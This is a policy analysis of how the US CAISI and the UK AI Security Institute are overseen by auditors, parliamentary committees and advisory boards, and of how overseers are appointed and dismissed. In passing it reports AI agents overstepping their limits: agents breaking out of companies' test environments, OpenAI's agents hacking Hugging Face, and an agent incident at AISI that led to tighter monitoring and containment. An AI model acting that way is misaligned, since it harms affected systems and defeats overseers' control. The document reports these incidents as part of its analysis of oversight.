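Auditors could start with the center's agreements with developers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft and gave no explanation, according to Transformer. An auditor could check whether the agreements let a developer delay a report or ask for changes, and whether some companies got better terms than others.

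Auditors could then compare test reports with earlier drafts. If a tester's draft called a jailbreak simple and the published version called it sophisticated, emails sent between the two versions might show who had asked for the change and whether the tester agreed. Commerce OIG noted similar wording across documents in a recent audit of NIST's semiconductor subsidies. It found that NIST had checked applicants' eligibility properly, but listed as a risk that four companies had submitted letters of support with similar language. Reviewing drafts and emails could also help establish who stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and how many finished reports CAISI was holding back.

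Staff moves are a third possible subject for the inspector general. CAISI lost one head after four days in April 2026 and the next after three months. The office could ask who decided on these changes and why, and whether staff who came from developers had stepped aside from work on their former employers. It also investigates individual cases. In the six months to March 2026, a patent office employee agreed to pay $500,000 to settle conflict-of-interest allegations that arose from one of its investigations.

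Criteria for auditing CAISI would be harder to find, because no statute specifies what it must produce. The auditors had much the same problem with the vulnerability database, so they used the White House budget office's general standards for managing programmes and NIST's own public promise. For CAISI, they could use the terms of its agreements, federal ethics law, its written testing procedures and the mission announced in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI.

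If CAISI had no written procedures or kept no drafts, the auditors could report that as a finding. When the Census Bureau could not produce records of how it had chosen the sites for a trial census, the inspector general publicly reported that it could not verify the choice and recommended better records. That finding was useful, but it did not show whether the sites were good ones. Similarly, an audit of CAISI might never detect a complaint that a developer made only by phone.

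### Technical and policy judgments

The database report is weakest on the technical question of whether NIST should calculate its own severity scores. Three of the inspector general's cybersecurity specialists scored a random sample of flaws, with two specialists analysing each flaw. They gave matching answers for only eight of 69 flaws, or 12%. The report concluded that scores depend on who does the scoring, and that NIST's analysts should spend their time on other work when a flaw already has a score.

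The 12% figure makes the scoring look more arbitrary than it may be. A basic score under the standard they used depends on eight separate ratings, such as how much access an attacker needs to begin with, and the auditors counted a match only if all eight were the same. Two people who agreed on each rating 76% of the time would match on all eight only about 12% of the time, if the ratings were independent. The test also measured the auditors' consistency and not that of NIST's analysts, who train for several months and have their scores double-checked. NIST replied that the result showed why a single, consistent scorer was valuable. (The auditors did have a fair point that NIST had offered no evidence of bias in other people's scores.)

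Auditors would face the same difficulty if they tried to decide for themselves whether a jailbreak was sophisticated. They would do better to check whether CAISI had defined "sophisticated" before the test and whether its testers had agreed with how the report used the word. The inspector general took this approach with the patent office's AI tools in 2025. Without having to evaluate the tools itself, it reported that the office had no measurable objectives for judging whether they worked.

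Auditors can run convincing technical tests when success is easy to recognise. FedScoop reported that the inspector general's staff simulated cyberattacks on the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. They planted malicious software and copied thousands of fake personal records, and the bureau failed to stop them. It is much harder to establish whether CAISI tried hard enough to make a model misbehave.

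US auditors also tend to leave policy choices alone, as the law requires the UK's National Audit Office to do. In 2024 the inspector general examined a rule that let American companies share some advanced chip technology with Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence. The auditors warned that the technology could reach China and recommended steps to reduce the risk. But they did not object to the decision to allow the sharing, according to *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. An auditor would probably treat CAISI's reliance on voluntary testing the same way.

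### Decisions made outside CAISI

An audit of CAISI could also miss the most important decisions about a model, because people outside CAISI may make them. The Commerce Department formally decided to use export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle between people with access to the president, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Neither the test nor the briefing appears to have had much effect on the outcome.

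Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also played a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Auditors who looked only at CAISI might therefore find that it had tested the models well but be unable to explain why the government blocked them. The inspector general could trace the decision further within the department, because the office also audits the Bureau of Industry and Security. Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), on export controls for China, came out that same month. But the inspector general has no authority over the White House, so the office could see written instructions that reached CAISI or the bureau, but not discussions among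 the president's staff.

GAO can examine several departments at once, but it too has had trouble getting records from the White House. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for information about who had met with his energy task force. A federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that the head of GAO had no standing to sue, and GAO did not appeal. Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to sue for agency records in 2017. A president can still block such a suit over some records, including those of internal deliberations, by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work.

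## Parliamentary, audit and advisory scrutiny of the UK AI Security Institute

The UK has no counterpart to the Commerce Department's inspector general, so outside scrutiny of AISI depends mostly on parliamentary committees, though the National Audit Office (NAO) can also examine it if needed. In the autumn of 2026 the committees gave a great deal of attention to AI, but mostly to the developers and the lack of an AI law, and rather little to how well AISI does its job.

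### From the director to Parliament

AISI is part of a government department and has no legal existence of its own. Its director therefore answers to Parliament through a chain of other people:

1. The director runs the institute and reports to senior officials in the department.
2. The department's most senior official, the permanent secretary, is normally also its accounting officer, who is personally responsible to Parliament for how the department spends public money. If a minister wants to spend in a way that the accounting officer considers improper or poor value, the accounting officer must ask for a written order. The NAO receives a copy, and the department normally publishes it.
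3. The minister answers in Parliament for policy on AISI and for what its officials do.
4. Parliament can question all of them, and can change the law or the budget.

This chain is better at catching wasted money than at catching weak testing. The accounting officer could formally object if a minister told AISI to buy computers it didn't need. But telling AISI to test a company less strictly when that company was about to invest in Britain would cost nothing, so the accounting officer's duties might never apply.

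Since July 2026 it has also been harder to tell who is in the middle of the chain. On 8 July the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and her permanent secretary, Emran Mian, answered 105 questions from MPs, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Later that month the new prime minister dissolved their department. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now has a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

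AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave evidence in October on a panel with Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, and Alexandra Jones, a director general from the business department, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). If AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, Little is presumably its accounting officer. In that case, the committee that has questioned AISI most actively is one that the Commons appointed to examine a different department.

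### What a select committee can demand

Select committees choose their own inquiries and decide what to publish. They have the formal power to send for "persons, papers and records", but they nearly always invite people instead, because they cannot always enforce a summons.

| What the committee wants | Can it insist? |
|---|---|
| AISI's director as a witness | Yes, formally, but the director speaks for ministers |
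| A minister, or any other member of either House | No, though ministers usually come |
| AISI's test reports and agreements with companies | Seldom, without a vote of the whole House of Commons |
| A developer's staff in the UK | Yes, formally, but the old penalties for refusing have fallen out of use |
| A developer's staff abroad | No |
| A government reply to its report | No, though by convention the government replies within two months |

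The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. In 2019 it found the political strategist Dominic Cummings in contempt for refusing to appear before a committee, but only admonished him, and he became the prime minister's chief adviser within four months.

The limit in the first row is more awkward for AISI. Under government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants give evidence to committees on behalf of ministers and under their direction, and must keep their advice to ministers confidential. If an MP asked de Zoete whether AISI had warned ministers about a particular model and whether they had ignored the warning, he would be expected to decline to answer, even though a committee checking on AISI's influence would need that information.

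Committees can, however, publicise problems. In May 2024 the Commons science committee reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused, since companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Access seems to have improved after that. Narayan told the Commons that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, but still in "voluntary collaboration" with the companies.

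### The Lords' warning of 2024

When AISI was three months old, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that AI developers might capture it. In its report, *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), the committee pointed out that developers of open models and developers of closed models were each seeking rules that suited them. It wanted stronger governance and transparency in AISI and its parent department to stop either group from capturing them. The technology law society SCL reported that the committee considered the danger "real and growing".

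The peers were not accusing anyone of corruption. They wrote of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", a phrase quoted in IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Their worry was that officials who relied on a small circle of experts would absorb that circle's view of which risks mattered. They suggested that officials build outside criticism into their work and consult publicly on proposed technical standards. For outsiders whom ministers appointed to senior AI roles, they wanted a public statement within six months confirming that any conflicts of interest had been dealt with. (Two years later Matt Clifford's position at ARIA raised much the same problem.)

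The government changed in July 2024, and the Lords did not debate the report until 21 November, more than nine months after its publication. During that debate, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), one peer was alarmed that the new technology secretary wanted to treat technology companies as if they were nation states. AISI still had no statutory basis in 2026, so ministers can undo any improvements they made to its governance.

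### The autumn of 2026

In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. AISI did not confirm a meeting for almost two months, then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained to de Zoete on 7 September that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan.

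There may be an innocent explanation, since AISI's parent department ceased to exist that July and the institute also had to investigate an incident of its own over the summer. But Byrne's letter was only a request, and a body with a legal duty to answer Parliament would have found it harder to neglect such a request.

He got his hearing five weeks later. On 22 September the committee, by then renamed to match the new business department, announced in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) that it had invited AISI as well as the companies. Three panels appeared on 13 October:

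- At 2pm the committee heard from four researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist. Former staff can be useful witnesses because they no longer speak for ministers, though they still have to protect secrets.
- At 3pm it heard from policy executives at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic's witness was Lord Booth-Smith, who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak's government founded AISI. As a peer, he was also someone the committee could not have ordered to attend.
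- At 4pm it heard from de Zoete and the two senior officials.

This order let MPs put the researchers' evidence to the companies straight away. It also meant that AISI's director shared the final panel with officials who had to defend the rest of government policy. The press was more interested in the first panel, probably because of warnings like the one Koopman (2026) reported in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*.

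Byrne's main complaint afterwards was about ministers, not AISI. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), he said senior officials had admitted that the government had "still not decided how or when it will act". The committee opened a long-term inquiry and promised to track its recommendations and return to unanswered questions. This follow-up could matter more than any single hearing, because an institute can get through one afternoon of questions quite easily if nobody later checks what it promised.

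Letters to ministers produced mixed results. Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and also raised the Clifford affair. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also asked what developers had to report after such incidents, and whether the government was confident in their testing. Byrne wrote to Narayan about regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, but had written an article for the *Times*, which he enclosed. He welcomed the committee's scrutiny and kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit the government to any of them.

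### Two reports and ten gaps

The committee published its findings on 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs praised AISI's work as "invaluable" and said that the voluntary cooperation and skilled staff behind it needed protecting. They also pointed out that cooperation does not guarantee early access to models. Nor does it guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements:

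1. No definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds for risk
2. No statutory power to obtain access to models
3. No independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. Too little control over training, containment and companies' internal use of models
5. No requirement to produce evidence of safety before release
6. No mandatory reporting of incidents
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment
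8. Too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed
9. Inadequate liability and redress
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

The second gap bears most directly on AISI's independence, because an institute that could require access would have less reason to worry about offending a developer. Closing the third and seventh gaps would require somebody to exercise new powers, and the report's summary leaves open whether that should be AISI, a new regulator or existing ones. The summary does make clear that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by scientists, should decide which risks to accept.

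All ten gaps concern the oversight of companies, not of AISI itself. This is understandable, since the committee was reacting to agents that had broken out of companies' test environments. But closing the gaps would make AISI more powerful without making it more accountable. Whistleblower protection might be a partial exception if it also covered AISI's own testers.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its inquiry started in July 2025 and held ten evidence sessions, including one with the AI minister. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

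This regulator would do a different job from AISI. The human rights committee was concerned with harms such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline, while AISI concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The committee complained that many regulators each deal with some of these harms and nobody coordinates the regulators' work.

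Ministers had earlier shown little enthusiasm for turning AISI into a regulator. When a member of the Lords asked about giving it binding functions, Lloyd of Effra (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* by describing AISI's research and saying that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. There is a good argument for keeping testing and regulation separate. A separate regulator that relied on AISI's tests would have its own reasons to complain if they were weak. If AISI were itself the regulator, it would have the power to block a model, and nobody outside would depend on its evidence in the same way.

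### The prime minister's response

By convention, the government's reply to the human rights committee was due in mid-November and its reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in mid-January 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a political response before the second deadline, at a Liaison Committee hearing on 30 November. The committee consists mainly of the chairs of other select committees and questions the prime minister a few times a year.

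Burnham read out parts of a letter that AISI's directors had sent him the day before. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). They also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). Burnham then proposed four principles for international agreement: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. Independent verification could mean placing independent experts inside the developers.

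As Byrne said, the principles echoed many of those in his committee's report. The report may have helped, but Burnham gave other reasons for acting, including AISI's advice, talks with other leaders, and conversations with developers, some of whom had told him that intervention was needed. He had also been planning since September to put AI at the top of the agenda for the UK's G20 presidency. None of the four principles commits the government to a British law.

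The episode is good evidence that AISI can reach the top of government, but weaker evidence that it can speak freely, because Burnham chose to publish the letter and it supported an announcement he was already preparing. If the directors had written that his own policy was failing, no rule would have required him to make the letter public.

### The National Audit Office

Unlike select committees, the NAO has a right to see the department's documents. Under the National Audit Act 1983, its head can examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department uses its resources, and can obtain the papers and explanations reasonably needed to do so. For AISI, that would include test reports, drafts and agreements with developers, but not normally papers that only the developer holds.

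The NAO chooses its own subjects. It checks the facts of a draft with the department, then publishes the report. The Commons Public Accounts Committee can then question the accounting officer about it, and the government formally states which of the committee's recommendations it accepts and when it will carry them out. AISI's accountability is strongest when the committee questions the accounting officer, because a named official has to explain published facts that the department has already agreed.

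The NAO also audits the accounts of AISI's parent department every year. AISI is a small part of those accounts, and the audit does not assess whether AISI's testers tried hard enough to break a model. The NAO's March 2024 study of AI in government covered how departments use the technology. The NAO is not known to have published a study of AISI itself.

The government started AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million. Auditors could examine whether AISI keeps its testers, how it decides which models to test and what happens to its findings after they reach developers. They could not question the policy of relying on voluntary access, but they could report which tests had been delayed or missed because of it. The 17 days in which AISI lost early access to new American models would be an obvious case to study.

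### The Taskforce's advisory board

AISI's predecessor did have a group of advisers. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced an external advisory board with seven members:

| Member | Position at the time |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | AI researcher at the University of Montreal |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center, formerly of OpenAI |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
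| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser |
| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security |
| Matt Clifford | The prime minister's representative for the AI summit |

Four of the seven members worked for the government in some capacity, so the board was outside the Taskforce but hardly independent of the state. None worked for a frontier developer, which was a strength. But the board had no one from a consumer group or trade union, and no prominent sceptic of the Taskforce's focus on extreme risks, so it would have been poorly placed to notice the groupthink that the Lords warned about a few months later.

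When the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government announced that the board would advise the new body. Little is publicly known about what the board did after that. Christiano soon went to work for the American institute, which would have made it awkward for him to advise the British one. No statute required the board to meet, publish its advice or have its vacancies filled, so it could stop operating without a public announcement.

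AISI does get some expert checking from outside users of its software. It publishes Inspect, which it uses to run evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it too. These users have good reason to find and report errors in the code, but they can't see how AISI applied it to an unreleased model or what AISI left out of the published result.

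### Classified work

Some of AISI's most sensitive work is closed to ordinary committees. Narayan told MPs in March 2026 that the institute works with "the national security community". Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may depend on classified knowledge. Select committees can hold private sessions, but their members and staff do not normally see secret papers.

Parliament has one body for this purpose, the Intelligence and Security Committee. By law it oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, along with other intelligence and security work listed in an agreement with the prime minister. The original agreement was made a decade before AISI existed, and the committee has repeatedly complained that security work has spread to departments the agreement doesn't cover. Even where the committee has access, the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports.

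The NAO could fill part of the gap because it audits the intelligence agencies and has staff with the necessary clearance. Another option is an agreement for AISI like the one from 2022, in which the government agreed to let the business committee see some sensitive material about the unit that screens foreign takeovers. This would at least let a few MPs compare what the institute tells the public with what it tells ministers.

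### The incident at AISI

Narayan reported AISI's own incident to Parliament on 7 September 2026. It involved an agent that the institute had deliberately given internet access. After detecting the problem, AISI stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. With advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, it then began tightening its limits on internet access, monitoring evaluations in real time and strengthening the barriers around the models it tests.

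That response is creditable and more open than the law required. But Narayan also said that existing best practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented all the incidents he described. So AISI, which tests whether companies can control their models, had apparently not taken precautions recommended by another part of the British government, the centre that advises on that practice.

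AISI also investigated its own incident. In Britain, a body with statutory powers, independent of both the airline and its regulator, investigates serious airliner accidents, but no such body exists for AI. An outside investigator could have asked who approved the internet access, whether any of the testers had objected, and how long the agent ran before someone noticed. AISI's investigators may have asked the same questions, but they were reporting on their employer. Three days before Narayan's statement, Onwurah sent a letter that included several good questions about OpenAI's incident but none about AISI's.

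### Inside or outside government

The case for keeping AISI inside government is mostly practical. Ministers set it up within months because they didn't need an Act of Parliament. It can handle classified material, and its directors can get a warning to the prime minister overnight. Developers may also be more willing to share an unreleased model with a research body than with a regulator that can fine them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and attracting talented staff.

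One argument for making AISI independent is that the ministers who oversee it also want things from the companies it tests. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, he announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The change of focus may well have been sensible, and there is no sign that Anthropic asked for it. But ministers were able to narrow AISI's remit by press release while negotiating with a company whose models it was testing.

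A new commercial role could make this worse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of firms that test and certify AI, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They recognise that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate. AISI would also have a second industry to please, since it would be promoting firms whose methods it ought to be willing to criticise.

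Making AISI independent of ministers would not by itself make it independent of developers. If it had its own statute and board but no power to require access, it would still have to ask companies for their models, and might have less to offer them in return. Parliament could instead give AISI a legal right of access and leave it inside a department. AISI could then risk annoying developers, but would still need a minister's approval to publish.

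Ministers could loosen that last constraint without moving AISI. Government statisticians work inside departments, but under their code of practice a senior statistician, not the minister, decides what to publish and when. Unemployment figures come out on schedule however bad they are. AISI's findings would need more redaction than unemployment figures, and some could never be published, but its director could have the same right to decide whether and when to publish the rest.

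## Who appoints, funds and dismisses the overseers

Rules on balance and conflicts of interest limit who can serve on an oversight body, but they do little good if the government it oversees can dismiss members, leave seats empty or withhold funding.

The dismissal of overseers is now a practical problem in the United States. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in one evening, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the job protection of officials at an independent agency. In Britain, by contrast, a prime minister would need a vote of both Houses of Parliament to dismiss the head of the National Audit Office.

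### Grounds for removal

The inspectors general were dismissed on 24 January 2025 in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". The dismissals affected all but two of the cabinet departments with an inspector general, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*.

The law lets a president dismiss an inspector general for almost any reason, but the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". The delay gives Congress time to find out whether the inspector general was investigating something awkward. Congress tightened the rule in 2022, after Trump dismissed several inspectors general in his first term. When he dismissed inspectors general in his second term, he gave Congress neither the notice nor the reasons.

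Eight of the 17 dismissed inspectors general sued. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them, as Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reported. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have sent Congress the required notice and dismissed them again a month later. She put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. In July 2026, after that decision, she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. By then the Senate had voted 53 to 43 to confirm a successor to Robert Storch, the lead plaintiff and former Defense Department inspector general.

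So a president who ignores the notice rule risks only a critical judgment eight months later and perhaps a bill for back pay, which is a weak deterrent.

### Vacancies

The Commerce Department's inspector general has authority over CAISI, but the post has had no Senate-confirmed holder since January 2024, when Peggy Gustafson resigned during a congressional investigation into alleged retaliation against a whistleblower. POGO's *Removed Acting Commerce IG Returns in Wake of Trump’s IG Purge* describes what followed. Gustafson's deputy, Roderick Anderson, took over. Leaders of a House committee from both parties then told President Biden that Anderson was entangled in the same allegations, and Biden brought in Jill Baisinger from outside the office. Trump removed Baisinger in January 2025, which left Anderson in charge again. Because Baisinger was only the acting head, it is unclear whether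 the notice rule covered her. In June 2025 Trump told Congress that he would designate Duane Townsend, a senior criminal investigator in the office.

A second law limits how long an acting head can serve. The limit is usually 210 days, or 300 if the post is vacant around the time a new president takes office, and a pending nomination extends it. On 1 December 2025 Townsend signed the office's annual report on the department's management problems as acting inspector general. GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*, sent to the president in September 2026, found that this use of the title was unlawful because the time limit had expired. It found no continuing violation because nobody was still using the title. Townsend had signed Commerce OIG's March 2026 report to Congress as "Performing the Duties of Inspector General".

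In practice, the law changed Townsend's title but left the post vacant. By November 2026 the White House had nominated inspectors general for six agencies, listed in Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026), but not for Commerce.

A temporary head can still do good work; the harsh audit of NIST's vulnerability database came out while Townsend was in charge. But an acting inspector general is easier to replace than a permanent one. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons, but can then install someone from any inspector general's office without a Senate vote. Government Executive notes that Trump had replaced the acting heads of three offices by September 2025. One was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation. The timing doesn't prove why Rocque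 was replaced, but other acting heads could conclude that reporting obstruction to Congress might get them replaced too.

Vacancies do more damage on a board because it needs a quorum. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism surveillance. One of its five seats was already empty, so only one member remained and the board could no longer open new projects or issue reports in its own name. A statute can reduce this risk by letting members stay until their successors arrive, but a government that likes an outgoing member can then keep them for years by nominating nobody.

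### Trump v. Slaughter

Until June 2026, Congress could protect members of certain commissions more strongly than a notice rule does, by passing a law that let the president dismiss them only "for cause", usually meaning inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court had approved this kind of protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

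Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without claiming any such cause, and she sued. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her, six to three, and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses some of it. The Court counted the FTC's powers to issue binding rules, judge cases and sue companies as executive power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice and that the majority had not explained why the Federal Reserve should be an exception.

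The ruling's effect on an outside overseer depends on what the overseer does. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that the Court did not fully define executive power, but held that an agency uses it when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". A board that could order frontier developers to hand over their models would almost certainly be using executive power, so Congress probably could not protect its members from dismissal. A board that only read CAISI's reports and published its opinion of them would have a better case for protection, but nobody has tested that case. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were courts and the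 Federal Reserve.

The powers that would make a US overseer effective against companies would also expose its members to dismissal.

The Court also left open whether Congress can still restrict the removal of officials whom a department head appoints. The ruling does not directly settle the inspectors general's case either, since a duty to give notice only delays a dismissal. Government lawyers had already argued that even this notice requirement was unconstitutional.

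Congress could also require Senate approval for more posts, or require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission can act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. Quorum and supermajority rules would restrain a regulator that the president had filled with allies, but they could easily backfire for an overseer, because a president who dislikes the overseer would be glad to see it unable to act. General procedural rules look more promising, since the Court has never questioned Congress's power to make them. For instance, a law that required CAISI to publish its test results within 90 days would bind whoever was in charge. The ACRS's duty to review each reactor application has worked this way, and it survived Executive Order 14300, which reduced the committee's other work.

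### The EPA's science advisers

Advisory committee members have even less protection than inspectors general, because most serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. Trump officials used this power when they ended the DHS AI board and replaced the CDC's vaccine committee. The Environmental Protection Agency gives a longer record, covering three administrations' worth of changes under two parties:

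- In 2017, under Trump, the EPA declined to renew nine of the 18 members of its Board of Scientific Counselors, who had expected the customary second term. It then told 38 members of the board's subcommittees that it would not renew them either. The ban on EPA grant holders came in the same year.
- In 2018 the agency disbanded a panel of about 20 specialists who were helping its clean air committee to review the evidence on soot.
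- In March 2021, under Biden, Michael Regan dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee, more than 40 people in all. He later appointed 47 members to the new Science Advisory Board.
- In January 2025, eight days into Trump's second term, the EPA dismissed everyone on the same two committees again.

Regan reasonably argued that the ban on grant holders had distorted the membership and that only a fresh start would repair it. Two of the advisers Trump's EPA had appointed sued over the new committees' balance, and a federal judge ruled against them. But once one administration has replaced a whole committee to correct its predecessor's choices, the next can give the same reason. Members of both committees normally served staggered three-year terms, but the agency could still end all the terms at once.

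### Length and staggering of terms

When terms are staggered, seats come up at different times, so no government can fill them all at once. If an AI institute's board has nine seats with six-year terms, and three seats come up every two years, a government fills six seats in four years. It has appointed a majority only once the second group of three expires, between two and four years after it takes office. With two-year terms, the same government would fill all nine seats within two years, and then fill them all again in the next two.

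| Terms on a nine-seat board | Seats a four-year government fills | When it has chosen a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Nine years, one seat a year | 4 | Never, unless a member leaves early |
| Six years, three seats every two years | 6 | In the second half of its time in office |
| Two years | 9, each of them twice | Within two years |
| Any length, with dismissal at will | 9 | As soon as it likes |

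With staggered terms, the number of seats a government fills is the total number of seats multiplied by its years in office and divided by the length of a term. To keep a four-year government to four seats out of nine, terms have to last at least nine years. Even then, a single resignation would give it a majority, and a government that won a second election would fill eight seats. A replacement for a member who leaves early should serve only the rest of that member's term, or the expiry dates will gradually bunch together.

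Whether a term is renewable can matter as much as its length. Members of the EU's scientific panel serve two years and can be reappointed, so those who want to stay have some reason to avoid displeasing the Commission. A longer, non-renewable term removes that incentive.

### Money, staff and agenda

A government can avoid the publicity of a dismissal by cutting the overseer's budget instead. Congress votes money for inspectors general, but the White House budget office controls when agencies can spend it. In October 2025 that office withheld funds from the council that inspectors general run jointly. The council's website for publishing their reports went offline, along with the sites of several individual inspectors general. The office released part of the money the following month, after Republican senators objected.

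Most advisory committees have no budget of their own, because the agency pays their costs directly. It usually supplies their staff too, as the NRC does for the ACRS and the AI Office partly does for the EU's scientific panel. An agency could weaken such a committee without changing its membership, by moving the committee's best analyst to another job or cutting its meetings from six a year to two. FACA makes this easier, because a federal official approves each meeting. A committee that can add items to its agenda, call its own meetings and hire even one or two people is much harder to weaken this way.

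### The Comptroller and Auditor General

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the UK's National Audit Office, is protected on nearly all of these points. The prime minister proposes a candidate but needs the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who by convention comes from the opposition. The House of Commons then votes, and the monarch makes the appointment. The holder serves one non-renewable term of up to ten years.

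| | UK Comptroller and Auditor General | US inspector general | Typical FACA committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Prime minister and an opposition MP agree; the Commons votes | President, with Senate approval | Agency head |
| Term | One, of up to ten years | No fixed term | Set by the agency |
| Who can remove | Both Houses of Parliament | President, after 30 days' notice | Whoever appointed the member |
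| Who sets the budget | Parliament, on a proposal from a commission of MPs | Congress, after a request through the president's budget | Agency |
| Staff | Own | Own | Agency's |
| Who chooses the subjects | The Comptroller | Mostly the inspector general | Mostly the agency |

The auditor's salary comes from a fund that needs no yearly vote, so ministers can't cut it in retaliation for a critical report. Gareth Davies took office in June 2019, and Britain has had six prime ministers since then, including the one who was about to leave when he started. Parliament could still abolish these protections through an ordinary Act, but it would have to do so in public.

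The closest American equivalent is the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO and serves a single 15-year term. Only Congress can start the removal process. *Slaughter* is less of a threat to this office because the GAO works for Congress. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, in a passage quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

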